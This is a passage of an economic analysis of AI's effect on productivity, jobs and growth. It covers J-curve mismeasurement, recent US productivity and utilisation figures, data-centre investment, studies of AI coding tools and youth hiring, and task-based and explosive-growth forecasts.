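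These estimates don't explain the slowdown after 2004. The gap between corrected and official TFP widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. If the 11.3 per cent gap in 2004 had built up over the previous 30 years, it would have widened by nearly 0.4 points a year. Correcting the figures would therefore raise growth by about the same amount in both periods. The J-curve is also a poor guide to timing, because on these estimates official figures were still understating TFP growth on average in 2004–17, half a century after firms began buying mainframes.

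Share prices are also an unreliable measure of intangible capital, since they rise with market power and investors' enthusiasm. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) attributes about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT appeared to seven companies. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, describes them as the stocks of the AI buildout. If investors are overvaluing these companies, applying the same method today would overstate their intangible capital.

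### The American record since 2022

In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson finds that labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the faster growth, because when it began, companies were investing very little in AI and ChatGPT had not yet been released. Americans had begun changing jobs and founding companies more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better.

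Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

The latest official figures are mixed. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in that quarter alone, so the previous three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 per cent.

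In February 2026, Brynjolfsson said that the J-curve's "harvest phase" had begun, after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Fortune). Later figures neither confirm nor rule this out. Productivity was 2.9 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Fleming, *Q1 2026*), and growth had slowed by the third quarter.

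Revisions can also change recent figures. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimates of output. The revision and the gain in the fourth quarter of 2025 together raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

TFP has picked up much less than labour productivity. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a briefing from the San Francisco Fed, compares three periods for American business:

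| Average growth, % a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Labour productivity growth is one percentage point higher than it was in 2005–22, but total factor productivity growth is only 0.2 points higher. Most of the remaining increase comes from new capital and from utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use the staff and equipment they already have. Together these contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution.

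Utilisation matters because ordinary TFP can rise without any better technology. When orders pick up, a factory may run its machines for longer and its staff may work harder. Output rises faster than recorded inputs, and the difference goes into TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) removes an estimate of this effect:

| Annualised growth, % | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
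|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Utilisation | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 |

Over the four quarters, TFP grew by 1.1 per cent, but TFP adjusted for utilisation fell by 0.42 per cent. Businesses raised output by using their existing workers and capital more intensively, and the adjusted series shows no sign of a gain from AI. The series does not yet cover the fast third quarter of 2026. Quarterly estimates of utilisation are also rough, so the fall of over 2 per cent a year in early 2026 is probably exaggerated.

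### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

Much of AI's visible effect on the economy comes from construction and equipment. Furman puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of $10.3 trillion in spending over 2025–32. That would average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms took.

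This spending has added surprisingly little to GDP, because America imports most of the equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $75 million of that goes on imported machines, GDP includes the $100 million as investment and then subtracts the $75 million as imports. Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, and assumes that three-quarters of the excess went on imports:

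1.3 × (1 − 0.75) = about 0.3 per cent of GDP

Furman gets almost the same answer from the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which also accounts for higher interest rates holding back other investment, such as housing. When he includes the extra spending by shareholders who feel richer, he estimates that the AI boom has raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He stresses that this result comes from only one model.

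None of this is a productivity gain from using AI. The simulation excludes such gains, and Furman says the signs of them are "debatable and not large". But a demand boom can temporarily raise measured productivity. If unemployment falls by 0.3 points and the labour force doesn't change, employment rises by only about 0.3 per cent, half as much as output. The rest of the rise in output has to come from longer hours and from firms using their staff and machines more intensively. The utilisation adjustment tries to remove the effect of this more intensive use.

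More efficient production of IT supplied over a third of the late-1990s acceleration in US labour productivity, on Oliner and Sichel's figures. America now imports nearly 90 per cent of the computers for its data centres, on Furman's assumptions, so most of the productivity gain from making them goes to other countries. The United States therefore has to rely more on gains from using the technology, which were the less certain part of the computer boom.

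Computers kept getting cheaper in the 1990s, but demand from the major AI firms, which committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, has pushed up the price of memory chips, according to the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). Part of the growth in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

Data centres also raise measured labour productivity by adding to capital per hour worked. An idle data centre counts for as much as a busy one, as unused computers did in the 1990s, and the waste shows up as weaker TFP. Either a rush to build ahead of demand or a J-curve would produce roughly the pattern of the past year, with plenty of new capital and weak TFP.

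### Evidence from industries and firms

If AI is already raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson tests this with each industry's contribution to national productivity growth, which is the industry's productivity growth rate multiplied by its share of all hours worked. An industry with 10 per cent of hours and 3 per cent growth contributes 0.3 percentage points. He compares the change in this contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of firms in the industry that had adopted AI by 2025.

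Productivity growth sped up more in industries that use more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing, which uses little AI, had one of the largest accelerations. Excluding retailing more than doubles the correlation and makes it much less likely to be due to chance, though Syverson admits that there is no good statistical reason to exclude it.

Li runs a similar comparison using growth in 2024–25, which is a better test of generative AI because it excludes the pandemic and the years before ChatGPT. She finds that the industries adopting AI fastest contribute no more to national growth than they did before the pandemic. Of the four heaviest users (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services increased its contribution by more than other industries did. However, two years is a short period and, as with computers,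 some of the heaviest users are industries whose output is hard to measure.

Most executives also report no effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms were using AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

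That expected gain is just under 0.5 percentage points a year, close to what greater use of IT capital added to the acceleration of the late 1990s. The forecast is at least internally consistent, since the same executives expect output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, which together imply about 1.5 per cent more output per worker. But very few of them have seen the gains they predict. They also answered by early 2026, so their reports of past effects don't cover the models released since.

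Furman gave a similar picture of firms in a July 2026 interview, which Feng (2026) wrote up for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. He divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use AI, with little result so far. Most have hardly begun to use it. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. He thinks AI may have added about 0.5 per cent to productivity in total since 2019.

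If all of that gain came from the successful tenth, and they produce a tenth of output, AI would have to have made them about 5 per cent more productive, which is quite believable. But the gain would account for only about an eighth of the extra productivity growth since 2019, if growth would otherwise have been 1.5 per cent a year. Ilian Mihov, an INSEAD economist whom Feng also interviewed, is more sceptical. He calculates that TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and has been falling in 2026.

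### How to tell a delay from no gain

Weak growth alone cannot support the J-curve, because a technology that never raises productivity produces the same figures at first. If the redesign in the earlier example had failed and the firm had gone back to making 100 units, its recorded productivity would still have been 0.95 during the redesign. Counting the 5 hours as investment, as the J-curve does, requires assuming that they created something worth what they cost.

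The model limits how much growth can be hidden. To hide one percentage point of growth in a year, unrecorded investment must rise by about 1 per cent of output, or $340 billion. That is equivalent to 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. To hide another point the next year, unrecorded investment must rise by the same amount again. Hiding a point every year for three years would require an average of 72 minutes a week per worker, including workers whose employers hardly use AI, and ten years would require 4 hours.

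Surveys could directly measure how many hours employees spend on AI training, failed trials and redesigning their work. A rapid increase in those hours would make the J-curve more plausible, while flat hours would mean there was no hidden productivity growth. The results would be more useful than share prices, though employees might find it hard to separate learning to use AI from using it.

A better test would follow firms that began redesigning their work around AI early. If the gain is only delayed, their output per hour should dip, recover and then overtake that of similar firms that waited. If there is no gain, it should return to where it started. Early adopters may be better managed, as in the studies of computers, so researchers would need firms that adopted early for reasons unrelated to their management. These could be firms in regions where a software supplier introduced an AI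 product first.

Gains at individual firms would still not prove that the economy had gained. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson pointed out in 2017 that two of the most profitable uses of AI were ad targeting and automated trading, in which one firm's gain is largely another's loss. If AI is used mostly for purposes like these, the firms that adopt it will do well but their industries will not. Syverson's and Li's comparisons are therefore worth repeating each year, even though the first results are unclear.

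The end of the investment boom will provide another test. Under the J-curve formula, measured TFP growth should overtake true growth when investment grows more slowly than the stock it has built up, because firms will have stopped diverting extra hours to investment and will be using what they built. If spending levels off and TFP stays flat, much of the investment was probably wasted. Economists would have to use utilisation-adjusted figures for this test, because a fall in investment would also reduce demand and leave staff and machines underused.

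National productivity figures are still too noisy to show whether AI's effect is delayed in the same way. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period was 57 per cent based on labour productivity but only 21 per cent based on adjusted total factor productivity (TFP). Adjusted TFP has fallen since, so the second figure would probably be lower now.

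When the same researchers, Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, gave the model only the data up to 1997, the result was similarly unclear, although the computer boom had already begun. Labour productivity also sped up before TFP in that period. This is a good reason not to treat the weak TFP figures as proof that AI has failed. It is only weak evidence that a boom is coming, because they compare the present only with a period that turned out to be a boom. They would also need to check how often the model's results were mixed before growth faded.

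### Is AI spreading faster than computers and electricity did?

Whether AI's effect is late depends on how far AI has spread. The table uses David's figures for electricity and computers, and the executives' survey for AI. It counts time from the opening of Pearl Street for electricity, Intel's first microprocessor for computers, and the release of ChatGPT for AI.

| Technology | Years since the starting date | How far it had spread |
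|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 7 | Under 0.5 per cent of factory power |
| Electricity | 22 | 11 per cent of factory power |
| Computers | 8 | 0.56 per cent of the services of business equipment |
| Computers | 21 | 18.4 per cent of the services of business equipment |
| AI | About 3 | 69 per cent of surveyed firms use it |

AI adoption appears far ahead of electrification, but the two are measured differently. The survey counts a firm as a user whether AI does most of its work or a few employees use it now and then. By that standard, a factory with one electric motor among a hundred steam-driven machines would have counted as an adopter. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

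Household use of AI has also grown quickly. The Stanford survey estimated that 115 million Americans, about a third of the population, were using generative AI by March 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899, 17 years after the Pearl Street station opened. AI users didn't need new wiring or a new machine, because they already had phones and computers. In that sense AI is a late stage of the spread of IT, and counting from 2022 overstates how quickly it spread.

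Whether AI's effect on productivity looks delayed depends on how adoption is measured. In David's model, productivity grows fastest when the new method accounts for a little over half of output. If adoption is 69 per cent, AI has already passed that point and the gains should be visible by now. If adoption is instead measured by the tenth of firms that report any effect, AI has spread about as far as electricity had in American factories in 1904, when the national gain was also hard to see. The second reading is more convincing because the model uses the share of output made by the new method, not the share of firms that own some of the equipment. Even on that reading, AI would have reached this stage in about 3 years, compared with 22 for electricity.

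Factory owners waited to electrify because motors were getting cheaper and their old buildings still worked, but these reasons apply only partly to AI. A firm that pays for AI by the month loses nothing when the price falls, so it has little reason to put off trying it. It has more reason to put off redesigning its work, because it can't recover the money it spends on that if next year's AI makes the new procedures obsolete. Rapid improvement in AI could therefore lead firms to subscribe early but delay reorganising, and reorganisation brought most of the gain in the electric factories.

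## What happens to the hours that AI saves, and to jobs?

American housewives seem to have spent most of the time that appliances saved on other chores or more of the same ones. Workers who use AI may likewise be spending the time it saves on more work. How people use the saved time matters for GDP, which can include the results of an extra hour of work but not the value of an hour's rest. It also matters for employment, because a company that needs fewer hours of work may hire fewer people.

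### How much time workers say they save

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask Americans who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results:

| | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
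| Employed adults who used AI for work in the past week, % | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| Work hours in which people used AI, % | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Work hours saved, % | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The time saved, 2.2 per cent of a 40-hour week, averages 53 minutes across everyone with a job, or about 2 hours 15 minutes for each person who used AI that week. These figures imply that users did 8.5 hours' worth of work in every 6.3 hours with AI, so it made them about 35 per cent faster at the tasks they used it for.

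If workers had spent all the time AI saved them working at their usual rate, AI would by now have raised output per hour by about 2.2 per cent. But the share of hours saved has grown by only about 0.4 percentage points a year since late 2024. A change that small is easy to miss in national productivity figures, which can move by several points from one quarter to the next.

Other surveys give different amounts. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) puts the average saving in Denmark at 2.8 per cent of work hours, or just over an hour of a 40-hour week. Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe* gives a median of three hours a week among European users in 2026, with a few people saving far more. All of these figures are guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. People are unreliable even at the easier task of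 estimating how long they usually spend on housework.

### Where the time goes

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers how they used the time that AI chatbots saved them. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent used saved time for other job tasks, and about 30 per cent spent more time on the same tasks that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. The answers overlap, but most of the saved time went to work.

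Some of that work exists only because of AI. About 8 per cent of users had taken on new tasks where their employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17 per cent had where the employer promoted them. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involve checking AI's output or making sure people use it properly. Another quarter involve fitting AI into the workplace, which is the kind of unrecorded investment the productivity J-curve describes.

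AI can also make work for people who don't use it. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Researchers who add up the hours that users save don't subtract this extra work, so their totals overstate what the workplace as a whole has saved.

Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than comparable workers, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT. The researchers could rule out an average effect on users' earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. They also found no effect among daily users.

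The records are good evidence that AI had not yet changed these workers' earnings. They are weaker evidence about leisure, because an employee who finishes a task early and reads the news for half an hour has the same recorded hours as before. The claim that people rest so little therefore depends on their survey answers, and some may not have wanted to admit taking longer breaks.

This evidence suggests that AI repeats the household pattern, except that an employee's extra output can count toward GDP if it becomes something customers will pay for.

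### From code to finished software

Programming is the best place to look for that extra output, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. A programmer saves changes in small batches called commits. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the team's shared code, and a colleague usually reviews it first. When the team has added enough changes, it publishes a release, a version that people can use.

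Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer took the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own took it to 180 per cent. The effect of all three together shrinks at each later stage:

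| Measure of activity | Level with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Between a line of code and a release, people have to decide what to build, check that the code does it, fit it together with other code and judge whether the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is only 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for it. A simplified version of their model, with invented equal weights, shows how much that matters:

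finished output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

| Code | Human effort | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

If human effort stays fixed, more code can raise output by at most 26 per cent. Once there is plenty of code, doubling human effort roughly doubles output. AI could also take over more of the checking, which would raise the limit.

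At one mid-sized software firm, code arrived faster than people could check it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the firm's engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

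Only part of that increase came from AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI and allowed for company-wide changes, was a 46 per cent gain. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that could be due to chance.

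The developers didn't use AI to work less. They were active on 15.2 days a month by the end, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, so most of it came from getting more done each day. Pull requests got bigger, which suggests that the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target.

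The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the pressure moved to the reviewers, who each had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

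The two studies agree more closely than their headline numbers suggest. At one firm, He and colleagues find that pull requests doubled. Demirer and colleagues find a similar 2.5-fold increase at the same stage, but they also find that most of it disappears before release. The firm that He and colleagues chose was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. In its older code, the gain was only about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

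A release can contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues therefore also measured how much people used new software. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the gain could be.

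### AI outside work

Just over half of Americans who use AI don't use it for work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's survey of March 2026. Among all users, 84 per cent use it to look for information, 55 per cent to ask for practical guidance and 54 per cent for writing. The Stanford researchers also cite figures from Aaron Chatterji and co-authors, in which the same three uses make up more than three-quarters of the messages that consumers send to ChatGPT.

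These categories don't separate home production from leisure. Using a chatbot to compare car insurance policies is a household chore, but asking it about Roman history is probably leisure. Asking for a recipe could even add to housework if it leads someone to cook a more elaborate dinner.

A chatbot can't cook dinner or wash clothes, the chores that home appliances changed most. It can help more with shopping, managing the household and children's homework. In a hypothetical example, if a family spends three hours a week on planning and paperwork and AI does a third of it, the family saves an hour.

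The Stanford survey doesn't show whether people save that hour, because it covered what they use AI for, not how long their chores take. Researchers could find out by collecting time diaries from the same people before and after they start using AI, with a separate entry for household planning and paperwork. They would need to account for who starts first because, as with washing machines, the busiest families may be the earliest users, which could hide some of the saving.

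### Who is not getting hired

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compare employment in the most exposed two-fifths with employment in the rest.

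Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The first group is therefore smaller than it would be if it had kept pace:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, or 19 per cent smaller

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

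Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between the two groups of occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so rising rates are a less likely cause.

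A better test is whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring, and in Denmark they were not. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between late 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8 per cent. But the share did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their margin of error allows a difference of at most 0.33 points, and 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so chatbots could explain no more than

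0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the fall. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but a firm might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, whether or not it encourages chatbot use now. The data also end in 2024, before wide use of the agents that write most of the code at the firm He and colleagues studied.

The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) finds that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs has fallen by 28 per cent.

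Yet total employment at French firms that use AI intensively does not differ clearly from that at other firms. The Banque de France also finds that fewer contracts are ending. Suppose 100 people used to leave a group of firms each year and 100 replaced them. If only 80 now leave and 80 join, hiring has fallen by a fifth but the number of jobs has not changed. Lower hiring is still bad for graduates looking for a first job, but it is not the same as AI replacing workers.

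Young people's prospects have worsened in AI-exposed occupations in all three countries. AI is a plausible cause, but the evidence does not yet show how much of the change it caused. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) similarly concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

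### Who owns the saved hour

A housewife decided for herself how to use the time her washing machine saved. When AI saves an employee an hour, the employer has paid for that hour and can ask for more work or, eventually, employ fewer people. Which happens depends largely on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 20 per cent, and competition forces firms to cut the price by 20 per cent as well. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1 per cent fall in price:

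| Price elasticity of demand | Change in output, % | Change in hours of work, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12 | −11 |
| 1 | +25 | 0 |
| 2 | +56 | +25 |

Home laundry was close to the middle row, since families washed more and the hours hardly changed. The app marketplaces look more like the top row so far, because developers are supplying more apps but people are using new ones no more than before. If companies' demand for their own software is equally weak, programmers will eventually have less work, even though each one produces more.

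The survey answers about saved time may also hide some of the effect on jobs. An accountant who spends two saved hours on "other job tasks" may be doing work that the firm would otherwise have hired a new graduate to do, and the survey doesn't include the graduate who wasn't hired. The Danish records show little sign of this up to 2024, but it would produce the pattern in the American payroll data, with steady employment for experienced workers and fewer openings for beginners.

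So for employment, an office worker today is more like the servant and the laundress, whose paid work machines replaced, than like the housewife. A worker whom AI replaces loses a wage, whereas a housewife whose appliances saved her ten hours a week lost no income, and offices were hiring if she wanted a job.

Such workers may also have fewer jobs to move into. Many married women moved from housework into clerical jobs, and office clerks are now among the occupations most exposed to chatbots. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that women's jobs are more exposed than men's on average. Evidence from Denmark is more hopeful. Chatbot users there have become more likely than similar non-users to move into a new occupation, particularly IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers. But people often change occupation because the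 new job pays better, so AI may explain little of the difference.

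## Which lessons should change forecasts of AI's economic effects?

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade differ at least tenfold, even among economists who use the same formula. The history of electricity and computers can improve these forecasts if forecasters apply each lesson to the right part of the calculation. For example, the slow electrification of factories is much better evidence about when a gain will arrive than about how large it will be.

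### One formula, two answers

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published what became the best-known cautious forecast. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got ten times the gain. The formula gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could help with × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

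The table takes the inputs from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could help with | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 |

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

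Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent over ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, compared with 0.68. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply to produce a roughly tenfold gap.

Both forecasts take the second input from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 per cent of suitable tasks. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing has been getting about 22 per cent cheaper each year, a trend that would raise the share to around half within ten years. For the third input, Acemoglu averages a 14 per cent gain among customer-service staff and a 40 per cent gain among professionals using ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel add a study that found a 56 per cent gain among programmers, and use a later, higher figure for customer service.

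Acemoglu's second input is hard to defend, since it assumes that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel probably overestimate the gains, because they take a 40 per cent saving from tasks that suited the AI tools and apply it to a much wider range of work.

Workers' reports of time saved provide a rough check on these forecasts. Multiplying the first three inputs gives the share of labour costs that AI saves, which is 1.2 per cent for Acemoglu and 12 per cent for Aghion and Bunel. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers reported that AI saved 2.2 per cent of all work hours. Even if half of that time never becomes extra output, the saving is close to Acemoglu's total for the decade. The workers' reports are guesses, and the gain doesn't yet appear in TFP statistics, but the reports make Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent look too low.

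*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to three scenarios for 2030 but does not assign them probabilities. Transformative AI means AI whose economic effects would rival or exceed those of the industrial revolution. The research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
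| Share of work tasks that AI affects, % | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks, % | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Fall in cost when they do, % | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Gain in TFP by 2030, % | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Gain in GDP by 2030, % | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32 |

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more computers and other capital to do the automated work. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030.

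Other task-based forecasts are closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate the gain separately for 65 American industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

Aghion and Bunel base a second forecast directly on history. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom, so they suggest that AI will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points. This assumes that AI will raise growth about as much as those technologies did, but their history doesn't determine how useful AI is. Aghion and Bunel also argue that a thirty-year lag like electricity's, counted from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, would put the gains in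 the next few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put them in the 2050s. David warned against using the electrical era to predict dates.

### Models of much faster growth

The task formula describes a one-off gain in productivity. Aghion and Bunel's version would give a rise of only 57 per cent even if AI did every task at no cost, and the formula is reliable only for small changes. Models of explosive growth add feedback, so that the gains from AI produce more AI.

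One kind of feedback works through ordinary production. Giving more machines to the same number of workers normally adds less and less output. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, and twice as many machines make twice as much. In the simplest model,

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

Suppose owners reinvest 30 per cent of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines makes 30 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 4 per cent a year. If it makes a dollar of output, growth is 25 per cent. Full automation can therefore cause explosive growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

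The other kind of feedback works through research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, and that automating research would make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, mainly because companies can add AI workers much faster than a human population grows. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find none decisive.

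Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, r. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
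|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long |

If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress fades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of the full automation of AI R&D. According to the paper, AI does not yet contribute enough to AI research for this to begin, but newer systems are probably approaching that point.

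### Bottlenecks

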